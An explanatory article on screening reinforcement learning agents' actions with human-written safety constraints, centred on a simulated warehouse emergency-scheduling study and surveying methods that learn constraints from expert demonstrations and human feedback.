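# Screening a reinforcement learning agent's actions with human-written safety constraints for fast decisions

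## What it means to screen actions with rules written in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. Nothing in this procedure rules out a dangerous action, and the program has to try actions to learn about them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that even after the program stops experimenting and acts on its best estimates, it is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe choices.

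In action screening, people write down beforehand which actions they forbid in which situations, and at every decision software removes those actions from the list before the learned program chooses. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *An Emergency Disposal Decision-making Method with Human–Machine Collaboration*, tried this on emergencies in a simulated automated warehouse: fires, equipment failures and shortages of packing material. They claim that screening makes decisions both faster and safer, but they publish no decision times.

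### A fire beside the packing station

Suppose a robot in such a warehouse has just taken flammable goods off a shelf and still has to put them on a pallet, seal them in packaging and send the pallet out. A fire starts at the next station, and a barrier has to go up between the two stations before the fire spreads. Something has to decide where the barrier job fits among the robot's remaining tasks.

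In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the program that makes this decision. Here the agent is the scheduling software, and the robot only carries out the schedule. The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose. Guo and colleagues include four things in it: the emergency jobs still to do, the condition of every station (normal, in an emergency, or lost), the steps of ordinary work left at each station, and the current positions of the emergency jobs among those steps.

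An *action* is something the agent can do in a given state. In this example, it is a slot in the robot's sequence. The robot has three steps left, so the barrier job can go in any of four slots: at once, after the pallet, after the sealing, or after dispatch. These are the *candidate actions*, the ones open to the agent before anyone applies a rule. Each step the robot finishes removes one slot from the list.

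After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. In the warehouse study, the reward is the change in an overall score that combines the ordinary work completed, the damage from the emergency, and the value of the stock at stations the emergency has not affected. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, not just the next one. For example, putting up the barrier at once may delay a shipment but lead to higher rewards ten minutes later.

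To compare actions by their long-run effect, many agents estimate a *Q-value* for each one. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action, the later terms are the rewards that follow, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Guo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.97, which gives a reward twenty steps away a little over half the weight of an immediate one. An agent that had the exact Q-values of the best possible policy could act perfectly, by that measure, by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

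A real agent has only estimates of Q-values, and in the warehouse study a neural network produces them. A low Q-value marks an action that the agent tends to avoid, and *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses Q-values this way. But a high Q-value doesn't guarantee that an action is safe, because it reflects only what the reward measures and what occurred in training. If open containers seldom caught fire in the training runs, the Q-value for leaving them open may be high.

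### One decision, from list to action

Suppose the warehouse staff have written one rule for this station: no emergency job may begin while flammable goods there are unsealed. Guo and colleagues also advise sealing such goods before dealing with the emergency. The Q-values in the table are made up for the example.

| Slot for the barrier job | Goods sealed by then? | Q-value | Result of the screen |
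|---|---|---|---|
| At once | No | 9 | Blocked |
| After the pallet | No | 7 | Blocked |
| After the sealing | Yes | 6 | Permitted |
| After dispatch | Yes | 2 | Permitted |

Without the rule the agent would take the first slot. With it, the decision runs as follows:

1. The software lists the candidate actions, all four of them.
2. It applies every constraint to every candidate, using what it has on record about the present state. Two candidates fail. The two that remain form the *permitted set*.
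3. The agent chooses from the permitted set. The highest remaining Q-value is 6, so the barrier job goes in after the sealing.
4. The robot carries out the schedule. The agent receives a reward and a new state, and the cycle starts again with a fresh list.

The usual tool for the second step is an *action mask*, which Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, define as a function that gives each pair of state and action a 1 or a 0. In the warehouse, this means looking up whether the goods are flammable and whether the robot has sealed them. Reboul and colleagues mention a more computationally demanding case, building design, where checking that one change to a plan meets the project's constraints can take extensive simulation.

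The screen removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Könighofer and colleagues call this pre-shielding and contrast it with post-shielding, in which the agent chooses first and the software replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. They reserve the word *shield* for a screen that software computes from a model of the environment to block actions that could lead to a violation later. The rule about sealing is much simpler. The order also matters in training, because a learning agent sometimes picks actions at random to explore. Guo and colleagues apply the mask first, so that even the random picks are permitted.

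Sometimes no action passes the screen, so the designers need a *fallback action*. For a vehicle, Könighofer and colleagues give the examples of braking or landing. A warehouse might halt the robot and call a supervisor.

Masks have had uses besides safety from the start. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes them as filters for actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe, and its first example is moves that a game's rules do not allow. A program can decide with certainty whether a chess move is legal, and an illegal move cannot happen anyway. But the robot can leave the solvent open and go off to build a barrier, and the rule that it should not is somebody's judgement about fires.

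Two other methods are easy to confuse with a screen. A penalty in the reward lowers the score the agent can expect from a dangerous action but leaves the action available, whereas a screen removes it. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost limits to the standard mathematical model of an agent and its environment. These limits cap a policy's expected total cost (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2026), so the agent may still take a forbidden action in a single decision if the average stays under the cap. Designers can use a screen and a cost limit together. The system in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Material Handling* (2023), which assigns jobs to vehicles, has a mask for the constraints that must hold at every step and a separate threshold whose weight the training process adjusts.

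### Before, during and after

People can contribute their judgement to such a system before it operates, while it is making a decision, or after the outcome is known. The warehouse design uses all three. Guo and colleagues list four human inputs: the length of the emergency job list, a corrected version of that list, approval or rejection of the list as it stands, and the safety constraints. Staff can set the constraints and the length of the list before an emergency. Correcting the list and approving or rejecting it are *live approval*, which takes place during the emergency. Operators later use the corrected lists as training labels when they retrain the model that predicts where trouble will spread.

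An emergency favours judgement in advance mainly because it leaves people so little time to judge actions as they arise. One time step in the warehouse simulation lasts three seconds, so a supervisor who thinks for half a minute uses up ten steps while the fire grows. Judgement after the outcome may improve the response to the next fire, but it comes too late for this one. With a rule that staff wrote last month, the only delay is the time it takes to check it.

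Written rules also need no examples. Guo and colleagues note that an agent that learns by watching human demonstrations needs many of them and copes badly with situations they don't cover. Serious fires are rare, and nobody will stage hundreds of them near flammable goods to collect demonstrations. A one-sentence rule about flammable goods can cover even kinds of fire that have never happened.

This argument rests on plausibility. Guo and colleagues tested their system with and without human corrections to the job list, and separately with and without the constraints, but they did not compare an advance rule with a live supervisor on the same decision. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares authors Yibo Guo and Mingliang Xu with the warehouse study, however, assigns highly uncertain, open-ended tasks to human-led decision-making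 and less uncertain tasks to the machine. Emergencies are uncertain almost by definition, and the warehouse study lists uncertainty as one of their four characteristics, along with suddenness, destructiveness and diffusion. So although the need for a fast decision is a reason to write rules in advance, the novelty of an emergency is a reason to have a person on the spot.

The solution is probably to split the judgement between rules written in advance and decisions made during the emergency. People can work out ahead of time that open solvent should not stand next to a fire, because that holds from one fire to the next, but which stations are threatened depends on the particular fire. The warehouse system divides the work in roughly this way. A person checks and corrects the list of emergency jobs, and the constraints govern where each job may go in the schedule.

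### Two meanings of "offline"

Guo and colleagues describe their constraints as the product of human experience "summarized offline". An *offline constraint* is a rule that people write before operation, but the software checks it at every live decision.

*Offline reinforcement learning*, by contrast, refers to algorithms that learn from previously collected data and collect no more during learning (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). An offline learner for the warehouse would have to derive a policy solely from a file of past states, actions and rewards, without trying any actions itself. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this from off-policy learning, in which the agent can use data from any policy but often continues to collect more.

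Offline constraints do not require offline learning. An agent that learns by live trial and error can work under them, and an agent that learned from a fixed file can work without any constraints. Readers of the warehouse study are likely to confuse the two, because it also calls its training "offline learning". Guo and colleagues mean that the agent trains in a simulator before anyone uses it, since early trial and error is too slow and clumsy for a real emergency. The agent still tries actions and sees their results in the simulator, so the training is not offline learning as Levine and colleagues use the term.

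### False blocks and missed hazards

A screen can go wrong in two ways. It can remove a safe action, which is a *false block*, or let through an unsafe one, which is a *missed hazard*. A false block can happen if the solvent came from the factory in closed steel drums and needs no further packaging. The rule still blocks the first two slots, and the fire has more time to spread while the robot wraps the drums. A missed hazard can happen if the stock record lists the solvent as detergent, or if the staff who wrote the rule were thinking of liquids and forgot gas canisters.

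Both definitions refer to what is actually safe, not to what the rule forbids. This makes false blocks hard to count. The robot never performs a blocked action, so the operating log has no outcome for it, and someone has to use simulation or expert judgement to work out what would have happened. Missed hazards are easier to see in the log, though an unsafe action that happens to cause no harm looks the same as a safe one.

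The two examples of a missed hazard have different causes, and together they show the method's central limit, which is that a screen is only as safe as its rules and the information the software applies them to. Könighofer and colleagues make this point about shields, which have far more mathematics behind them than a hand-written rule. A shield can guarantee that the agent never enters a state labeled "collision", but not that a camera system classifies the object ahead correctly. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield gives no protection against reaching it.

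In the example of the fire beside the packing station, a rule about flammable goods depends on the kind of goods at each station, which is not among the four parts of the agent's state. In Guo and colleagues' design, that information is an input to the separate model that predicts how an emergency will spread. The rule must therefore draw on another record, and every mistake in that record becomes a screening mistake.

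A rule like this one is limited to the consequences its writers worked out in their heads. They presumably pictured a fire some distance away and a robot that seals a pallet quickly. If sealing takes one minute and the fire takes five to arrive, the rule works. If the fire takes forty seconds, it reaches a partly sealed pallet with no barrier in the way, even though the software applied the rule exactly as written.

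## A worked case from an automated warehouse

Guo and colleagues use the sealing of flammable goods only as an illustration. The two rules they tested both concern broken equipment and apply at the end of a longer process. Software predicts where an emergency will spread, a person corrects the prediction, and a learning agent fits the resulting jobs into the day's work. The published results make it hard to tell how much the rules contributed, partly because the paper is inconsistent about which agents had to obey them.

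### Finding the stations in danger

Guo and colleagues represent the warehouse as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a station, such as a shelf, a picking area or a conveyor, and an emergency at one station can spread to others. The first phase of the method predicts which stations an emergency will reach.

A neural network called GACRNN makes the prediction from eight numbers for each station: the type of goods, their quantity, the type of any emergency, the station's record on its ordinary work, and four measures of how central the station is. One of the four, betweenness, measures how many of the shortest routes between other stations run through this one. The network combines each station's numbers with those of its neighbours and uses how they changed over the past minute to predict the next minute.

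The network estimates how likely each station is to be normal, in an emergency, or lost. The software keeps the stations that are more likely than not to be in an emergency, sorts them by probability, and cuts the list to a length that staff have set. A display shows current emergencies in red and predicted ones in yellow. The operator can add a station, delete one, or have the network predict again.

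The network classified a station's condition correctly 86% of the time on test data. That figure overstates its performance if most stations are normal most of the time. Its recall, the share of true cases that it found, was 0.65, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.79. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they average these figures over the three conditions. If the recall figure describes endangered stations, the network misses about one in three of them. An older network, DCRNN, matched its accuracy and had slightly higher recall (0.66), so the new design adds little on these measures.

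The agent schedules jobs only for stations on the list. If the network misses a station and the operator doesn't add it, no screening rule about where to place jobs can correct the omission.

Guo and colleagues tested the operator's contribution with five emergencies at random times and a list of seven jobs. The number of active emergencies "did not differ much" with and without the operator, though with the operator it fell somewhat faster and the job list was shorter. They don't report how many operators took part or how long the corrections took. They acknowledge that operators make mistakes and that a wrong correction could distort later predictions once it becomes training data. To address this, they use a training technique that balances human corrections against the network's own predictions, but they report no test of how well it handles bad corrections.

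### Placing a job in the work sequence

In the second phase the agent inserts each job on the list into the work sequence of its station. The sequence is a chain of steps joined by arrows, which Guo and colleagues call edges. The agent may not rearrange the ordinary work. It can put the emergency job on any edge, before the first step, or after the last one. A sequence with $e$ edges therefore offers

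$$|P| = e + 2$$

positions. The robot in the fire example had three steps left, which makes two edges and four positions. Five steps make four edges and six positions. A station with no work left has a single position.

Formally, one action assigns a position to every job on the list at once. Seven jobs with six positions each would give $6^7$, or 279,936, possible actions. But in the step-by-step description of the algorithm, the agent seems to place one job at a time, which needs only six Q-values per job.

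The agent is a Double DQN. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates a Q-value for every action and learns from stored past decisions. A plain DQN tends to overestimate Q-values because it uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to evaluate it. It therefore tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated, and then relies on those overestimates when learning. A Double DQN uses one network to pick the action and another to evaluate it. The published formula for the networks' learning target does not include the mask, although the formula for choosing an action depends on it.

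The reward has three parts:

- *Ordinary work* ($R_{work}$) is the share of steps completed, averaged over the stations that have work. A lost station counts as zero.
- *Emergency damage* ($R_e$) adds up the value of the affected stations, which falls as the emergency continues. A lost station counts as negative, and the loss is larger if it was well stocked and close to other stations.
- *Safe stock* ($R_n$) is the value of the goods at stations that the emergency has not affected.

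Guo and colleagues combine them into one score,

$$Z = \beta R_{work} + (1-\beta)\,\eta(R_n + R_e),$$

where $\eta$ rescales the two emergency terms and $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward for a step is the change in $Z$. If one simply adds up these changes over a run, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final score minus the starting score is left. A negative total means that the warehouse finished in a worse condition than it started, which is normal in an emergency.

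The weight $\beta$ changes with the situation. The intention is that a fast-moving fire should reduce the importance of ordinary work, and that a small disruption should leave it mostly intact. The printed formula is

$$\beta = \sigma\left[R_{work} - (R_n + R_e)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This appears to do the opposite. Suppose that $R_{work}$ and $R_n + R_e$ both start at 0.8, so that $\beta$ is 0.5. A fire then brings $R_n + R_e$ down to 0.2 while the robots keep working at the same rate. Now $\beta$ is $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.65, and ordinary work counts for more than before the fire. This may be a misprint, and staff can also set $\beta$ by hand. But if the code matches the formula, the agent's score gave more weight to shipping orders just as a fire was spreading.

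The agent's short horizon is another problem. With a discount factor of 0.97 and three seconds per step, a reward five minutes away has about 5% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away has about 0.2%. A delay that reaches other stations half an hour later therefore has almost no effect on what the agent learns. Guo and colleagues say they chose a small discount factor to maximize the final total reward, but a value closer to 1 would suit that aim better. A written rule has an advantage here because discounting doesn't weaken it. Staff who know that a stopped conveyor will eventually hold up the whole building can put that knowledge into the mask.

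### One screened choice

Suppose a scanner breaks when the robot has five steps left at a station. The robot must release the carton under the scanner, shut the scanner down, clean the lens, restart the scanner, and scan the waiting cartons. The repair could go before the first step, between any two consecutive steps, or after the last, which gives six possible positions. One of the tested rules forbids a repair before the shutdown step, so it blocks the first two positions.

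The mask works on the Q-values:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \begin{cases} Q(s,a) & \text{if the rules permit } a \\ -\infty & \text{if they forbid it} \end{cases}$$

When the agent is not exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest $\tilde{Q}$. The Q-values below are invented, and they are negative because the score usually falls during an emergency.

| Position for the repair | Q-value | Permitted? | Q-value after the mask |
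|---|---|---|---|
| Before releasing the carton | −0.10 | No | −∞ |
| After releasing the carton | −0.14 | No | −∞ |
| After the shutdown | −0.22 | Yes | −0.22 |
| After cleaning the lens | −0.25 | Yes | −0.25 |
| After the restart | −0.31 | Yes | −0.31 |
| After scanning the cartons | −0.60 | Yes | −0.60 |

Without the mask, the agent would start the repair immediately, while the scanner is still running; with it, the repair starts right after the shutdown. The agent's estimate for shutting down first is 0.12 lower (−0.22 instead of −0.10). That estimate doesn't include the danger of working on a running scanner unless the reward accounts for it.

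Setting the blocked Q-values to minus infinity is safer here than setting them to zero. Every permitted position has a negative Q-value, so zeros would rank the two forbidden positions highest.

The mask also changes training. Guo and colleagues start with an exploration rate of 0.9, so the agent makes nine in ten of its early choices at random. Without the mask, it would pick from all six positions, and a third of those random picks would be forbidden. That is 30% of its early decisions at this station, not counting any forbidden positions it would choose because of their Q-values.

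The rule also permits a hazardous repair after the restart, when the scanner is running again. The agent avoids scheduling the repair there only because that option happens to have a lower Q-value. "No repair before the shutdown step" is a sensible instruction to a technician, who understands that the machine should stay off during the repair, but software that checks only the order of the steps would allow it.

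### The rules and the simulated warehouse

The other tested rule gives priority to repairing a failed conveyor. Guo and colleagues explain that putting off a conveyor repair until after working hours delays normal operations and eventually affects other stations. So this rule is mostly meant to keep work moving, whereas the shutdown rule is closer to safety in the ordinary sense. Guo and colleagues group both kinds of rule under "human experience constraints", along with limits on what is technically feasible.

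A mask can only block positions, so a priority rule presumably has to block the later ones. In the simulation, a conveyor station has only one step of ordinary work, so a repair can go either before or after it. If the rule blocks the position after the step, the agent has nothing left to decide, because the human-written rule has already fixed when the repair happens.

It is also unclear how often the agent uses the mask at a broken machine. Guo and colleagues write that the software inserts the job "directly" when the station itself is in an emergency, and that the agent selects a position otherwise. Read literally, this means the agent makes no initial choice at exactly the stations the two rules are about, so the mask would matter only if the agent moved the job later. They may mean something weaker by "directly", but the paper doesn't make this clear.

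The simulated warehouse has 150 stations: 80 for storage and picking, 25 for incoming goods, 25 for outgoing goods, 10 on the roads that vehicles use, 8 for security and 2 for other purposes. Each run lasts 600 steps of three seconds, or 30 minutes. Guo and colleagues set up three scales of difficulty:

- Scale 1 starts with four emergencies and no fire.
- Scale 2 starts with four emergencies, including fire.
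- Scale 3 starts with six emergencies and no fire.

Neither tested rule mentions fire or flammable goods. The results at scale 2 therefore show how an agent with two rules about equipment performs when there is also a fire, and they provide no evidence for the sealing rule.

The agent trained for 1,500 runs. It learned from a memory of its latest 2,000 decisions, which covers just over three runs if it stored one decision per step.

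### The results

Guo and colleagues compared their screened Double DQN with a DQN and with a greedy method, which chooses whichever action looks best at the moment. The table gives their averages.

| Scale | Method | Ordinary work completed | Station failure rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greedy | 72.6% | 53.3% | not given |
| 1 | DQN | 84.8% | 24.2% | −0.563 |
| 1 | Screened Double DQN | 88.6% | 11.7% | −0.306 |
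| 2 | Greedy | 60.2% | 52.0% | not given |
| 2 | DQN | 78.2% | 40.8% | −0.685 |
| 2 | Screened Double DQN | 85.8% | 27.3% | −0.217 |
| 3 | Greedy | 65.5% | 56.6% | not given |
| 3 | DQN | 71.3% | 38.7% | −0.586 |
| 3 | Screened Double DQN | 88.3% | 23.6% | −0.310 |

The screened Double DQN did best on every measure at every scale. Its failure rate was 12 to 15 percentage points below the DQN's. Its lead in completed work grew from about 4 points at scale 1 to 17 points at scale 3.

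Guo and colleagues calculate the failure rate by dividing the number of affected stations by the number of jobs on the emergency list times the number of time steps. A rate of 11.7% therefore doesn't mean that 11.7% of the 150 stations failed. With seven jobs and 600 steps, even 150 affected stations would give a rate below 4%, so they must be adding up the affected stations over time. A longer list also lowers the rate, even if no station is safer. The rate can be used to rank methods that work from the same list, but not to predict how many stations a warehouse will lose.

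Guo and colleagues write that the training curves show the agent's reward was lowest at scale 2, the scale with fire, but in the table the same agent has its best average reward at scale 2. Both could be true if the curves and the averages cover different runs, but Guo and colleagues don't say whether they do. The table also has no error bars or other measure of spread. Two DQN training sessions with the same settings can produce noticeably different agents, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

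### How much of the gain comes from the rules

The gap between the DQN and the screened Double DQN does not isolate the effect of the mask, whether or not the DQN also had one. The table's labels suggest it did not, but the text calls the baseline "DQN with human experience constraints". If the text is right, both agents had the mask, and the gap measures the change from DQN to Double DQN. If the table is right, the gap combines the change of algorithm with the effect of the mask.

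There is some evidence for each. Double DQN mainly corrects overestimates, so it seems unlikely to halve the failure rate at scale 1 on its own, which suggests that the DQN lacked the mask. But Guo and colleagues report that a Double DQN without constraints failed to converge at scale 2 (its rewards never settled). A plain DQN without constraints would probably have struggled at least as much, yet the DQN in the table completed 78.2% of the ordinary work at that scale, which suggests that it had the mask. I find the second argument a little stronger.

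 If the DQN did have the mask, the table contains no agent that learned without it.

The only direct test of the rules compares the Double DQN with and without constraints. The constrained agent learned quickly, and its reward did not fall very low while it explored. Guo and colleagues report only reward curves for this test, not failure or completion rates. They introduce it as a test at scale 1 but describe the unconstrained agent's failure to converge as happening at scale 2.

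This is reasonable evidence that the mask helped the agent learn. An agent that makes most of its early choices at random will do better if the mask has already removed the bad options. The curves are much weaker evidence about safety after training, because the unscreened agent never converged, and different settings or longer training might have fixed that. A fairer comparison would be with an unscreened agent that had learned the task properly.

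The paper also doesn't report how many unsafe actions the agents took. The screened agent should break no rules by design, so the useful figure would be how often the unscreened agent broke them. The shutdown rule is essential if a trained agent schedules a repair before the shutdown every few minutes, but it is little more than a safeguard against rare mistakes if the agent seldom does this. The reward can't replace this count, because none of its three parts directly penalises a repair on a running machine.

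The claim of faster decisions is also untested, because Guo and colleagues report no decision times. They comment on speed only once, noting that the greedy method took longer to run. They attribute this to its recalculating the job list after every update, which is unrelated to the mask.

### Learned constraints and later work

In the same month, Guo and Mingliang Xu released a second warehouse preprint that takes a different approach to constraints. In *Emergent Incident Response for Unmanned Warehouses with Multi-agent Systems*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) object that experts who design constraints by hand "cannot consider all constraints in the environment" and point out that most hand-written constraints are static, while warehouse conditions keep changing.

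Their software learns constraints from simulated incidents and from logs of real ones, which logistics companies supplied. It produces a grid of ones and zeros that marks which things around an agent are subject to a constraint, and a threshold for how many times the agent may enter an unsafe state. This threshold is looser than the mask in the single-agent study, which allows no exceptions. The method still relies on human judgement. The software learns by comparing its grid with a correct one, so somebody or something has to label the logs first. People also chose the three kinds of constraint: time, space and resources. The space constraint, for example, is a minimum distance between machines.

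The multi-agent study compares a basic method, a version with the learned constraints, and a full system that also rewards agents for exploring unfamiliar states and handles delayed rewards differently. This separates the effect of the constraints from that of the other improvements. With three agents and six incidents in one layout, the share of locations with an incident was 53.1% for the basic method, 45.3% with the constraints, and 6% for the full system. Across all nine combinations of layout and scale, the constraints lowered this share by 4 to 14 percentage points, and the full system lowered it by another 33 to 43 points. In one combination, the agents with constraints resolved a smaller share of incidents than those without, 53.2% against 57.9%.

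The basic method already contains a safety layer, so these figures don't compare using constraints with having no protection, and learned constraints may behave differently from written ones. Still, the constraints account for a small part of the total gain, which is a reason not to credit the mask with all the improvement in the single-agent table. Guo and colleagues do not count safety violations in the multi-agent study either. They measure only reward, completed work, incident losses and completed responses.

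The single-agent study by Guo and colleagues seems to exist only as a preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no other version, though a single bibliography entry is weak evidence that no journal version exists. There is also no sign that another group has replicated the study.

Members of the group have continued to work on shared decision-making between people and machines. The 2025 review by Li and colleagues cites a 2023 method for planning support work on carrier-based aircraft and a 2025 method for planning the routes of mixed teams of agents. Its 149 references do not include the warehouse preprint on action screening. The review lists the dynamic division of tasks between people and machines among the unsolved problems and describes the field as at an early stage.

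## Turning human judgement into constraints

The two rules in the warehouse study take one sentence each, and any scanner or conveyor technician could state them. Much of what experienced people know about danger is harder to write down. Designers can take constraints from written procedures and law, ask experts to state them, extract them from records of how experts behave, or show people particular cases and ask which are dangerous. With each successive method, people have to put less into words and the software has to infer more.

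### Procedures, law and expert advice

A written limit takes the least work to turn into a constraint, because somebody has already decided what it should be. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that has to keep its electricity use below a threshold. It can switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but the law allows only three switch-offs a day. Software can apply this daily limit with a counter, and the agent's state includes the number of switch-offs left.

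The legal limit on switching off the air conditioning gives no guidance on when to use the permitted switch-offs. An untrained agent that switched it off in half of all periods would typically use them up within an hour and a half. So Stappert and colleagues add a rule that an energy manager might suggest, which permits a switch-off only when the forecast for the next period is above a set level. The expert has to supply that level as well as the idea for the rule. Procedures also leave out whatever their writers expected a human reader to understand. For example, a technician would read the ban on repairs before the shutdown step as an order to keep the machine off.

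Expert advice is often a recommendation and not a ban. To turn it into a mask, Stappert and colleagues permit the recommended action $h(s)$ and those close to it:

$$m(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |h(s) - a| \le M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One of their examples is a stock-keeping rule to order enough to raise the total number of units in stock and in transit to 18. If the total is 8, the rule recommends ordering 10. The agent orders in tens, so with $M = 10$ the mask permits orders of 0, 10 or 20 and blocks those from 30 to 100. A one-sided version permits any order of 10 or more.

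An order of 30 is unusual but harmless, so judged on safety alone, every block this mask makes is a false one. The mask is useful only if the rule of thumb is good, and in some of Stappert and colleagues' inventory tests it was not. They write that, to their knowledge, masks had previously been used only to exclude invalid actions, but Guo and colleagues had already put human experience into one in 2023.

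Interviewing experts takes little of their time, but they can report only what they remember and can put into words. For example, the staff who thought of liquids but forgot gas canisters would forget them in an interview too.

### Rules extracted from behaviour

An expert may follow a rule without being able to state it. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022) recorded 15,000 steps of an expert's behaviour and trained a decision tree to predict the expert's action from the state. A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions, so each path through it can be read as a rule, such as "if the pole leans right and the cart is moving left, push right".

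Support and confidence determine which paths become rules. *Support* is the share of recorded states to which a rule applies. *Confidence* is the share of those states in which the expert took the rule's action. Müller and colleagues required a support above 0.005 and a confidence above 0.95 for their shorter, filtered rule sets.

These rules require the agent to take the expert's action. If the agent picks a different one, the software replaces it with the expert's, which has the same effect as a mask that blocks every other action. Müller and colleagues tested the rules on a novice that acted at random. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the novice scored between 8 and 95 on its own. With the full rule set it sometimes matched the expert, though its score dropped to 167 in some runs. The rules brought no improvement on a harder task, walking on two legs, which the expert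 hadn't mastered either. All the experts were trained agents, so the study does not show how well the method works on recordings of people.

If recordings already exist, this method takes almost no human effort. But it copies an expert's habits as well as their caution. In a simulated moon landing, the expert headed for the landing pad even from far away, and the resulting rules forced the novice into risky manoeuvres that ended in crashes. Müller and colleagues suggest recording only demonstrations of critical situations. They also note that a guarantee against wrong decisions would require demonstrations of every critical state, and that only the expert can tell whether the recordings include them all.

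The thresholds make this problem worse for emergencies. A support of 0.005 is 75 steps out of 15,000, so a situation that takes up 75 steps or fewer gets no rule of its own and can fall under a rule for normal conditions. Suppose one branch of the tree covers 1,000 steps, and the expert drove on in 970 of them and braked in the other 30 because someone was in the way. The confidence of "drive on" is 0.97, so the algorithm accepts the rule and stops splitting that branch. The software will then force the agent to drive on in the 30 cases where the expert braked.

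### Judging recorded runs

People can often recognise danger without being able to define it. RLSF, a method introduced in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), uses this ability. An evaluator watches a recording of a whole run, which the software then divides into segments. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and does not have to say what or when.

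The software has to work out which steps were to blame. It gives every step the label of its segment and then compares how often each combination of state and action appears under each label:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}$$

Here $d_g$ is the frequency in safe segments and $d_b$ is the frequency in unsafe ones. If the result is below one half, the software treats the action as unsafe in that state.

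Suppose a robot drives past a charging point in 100 segments, and in 60 of them it spills solvent a minute later. Driving past the charging point is harmless, but it scores 0.4 and counts as unsafe. The spill never appears in a safe segment, so it scores 0. If the evaluator notices every hazard and the recordings cover every state, RLSF can therefore produce false blocks but no missed hazards. Shorter segments reduce false blocks but require more labels.

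Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on simulated robots and vehicles. In seven environments that allowed no violations, the agent broke the constraint in at most 1.9% of steps. In seven of the eleven benchmark environments, it earned roughly 80% of the reward of the best agent that knew the true costs. To save labels, the software shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison this took about 1,950 queries, which would take 16 hours at half a minute each. In the driving tasks and those with small obstacles, the evaluator had to label each step individually. An untrained driver was so dangerous that every longer segment would have been unsafe, so the evaluator would have had no safe segments for comparison.

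Judgements people make about one robot can be reused to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned the costs with a simple robot, then used them to train a four-legged one without collecting new labels. On one task, the four-legged robot violated the constraint in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained with the true costs, but it earned less reward.

RLSF still needs someone to set the total cost that a run may incur. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement. Its method, TraCeS, learns both the costs and the limit from recordings that each have a single label, safe or unsafe. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run is still safe, and the step gets more blame the further this probability falls. A step that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.45 multiplies it by a factor of 0.5 and gets much of the blame. A step with a factor of 1 leaves the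 probability unchanged and gets none.

The agents trained with TraCeS stayed within the hidden limit on all twelve tasks. On the eight tasks with detailed figures in the main comparison, TraCeS used between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled runs. RLSF used between 3,244 and 15,227, and needed fewer than TraCeS on only two of the eight tasks. Low and Kumar also pretrained both methods on an existing dataset labelled by a script.

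TraCeS tends to attribute a violation to the steps around the moment when the total cost crosses the limit. This is reasonable for harm that builds up, such as exposure to smoke, but it can single out the last of 26 equally bad actions. The score for an action also depends on the run so far, so TraCeS doesn't directly provide a mask that can be looked up from the current state. RLSF's yes-or-no costs could serve as one, although Chirra and colleagues use them to train an agent under a cost limit. In both studies, a script that knew the true costs supplied the labels during training, so the results don't show how either method handles inconsistent human labels, such as those of a tired supervisor who labels the same spill safe one day and unsafe another.

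### Asking about actions nobody has taken

A recording contains only what the agent did, and few warehouses have recordings of robots driving away from open solvent during a fire. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) have the agent ask a person before it acts. The agent shows the person two possible actions and asks which is better and whether at least one would be catastrophic. They call a warning of catastrophe a *justification*. If the person gives one, the agent asks hypothetical queries about other actions it could take from the same state.

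The test environment is a small island on a grid. The agent has to reach a goal by moving one square at a time, and it "dies" if it enters the water. It always asks a question in a state where it has not asked one before. In the cautious setting, each question multiplies the probability of asking again in that state by 0.95, so the probability is about 60% after ten questions. In the relaxed setting, the factor is 0.8 and the probability after ten questions is about 11%. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated training runs for each method and setting.

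| Measure | Preferences only | With warnings | With warnings and hypothetical queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per run, cautious | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Runs with at least one death, cautious | 6.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Runs with at least one death, relaxed | 23.5% | 17.2% | 9.8% |
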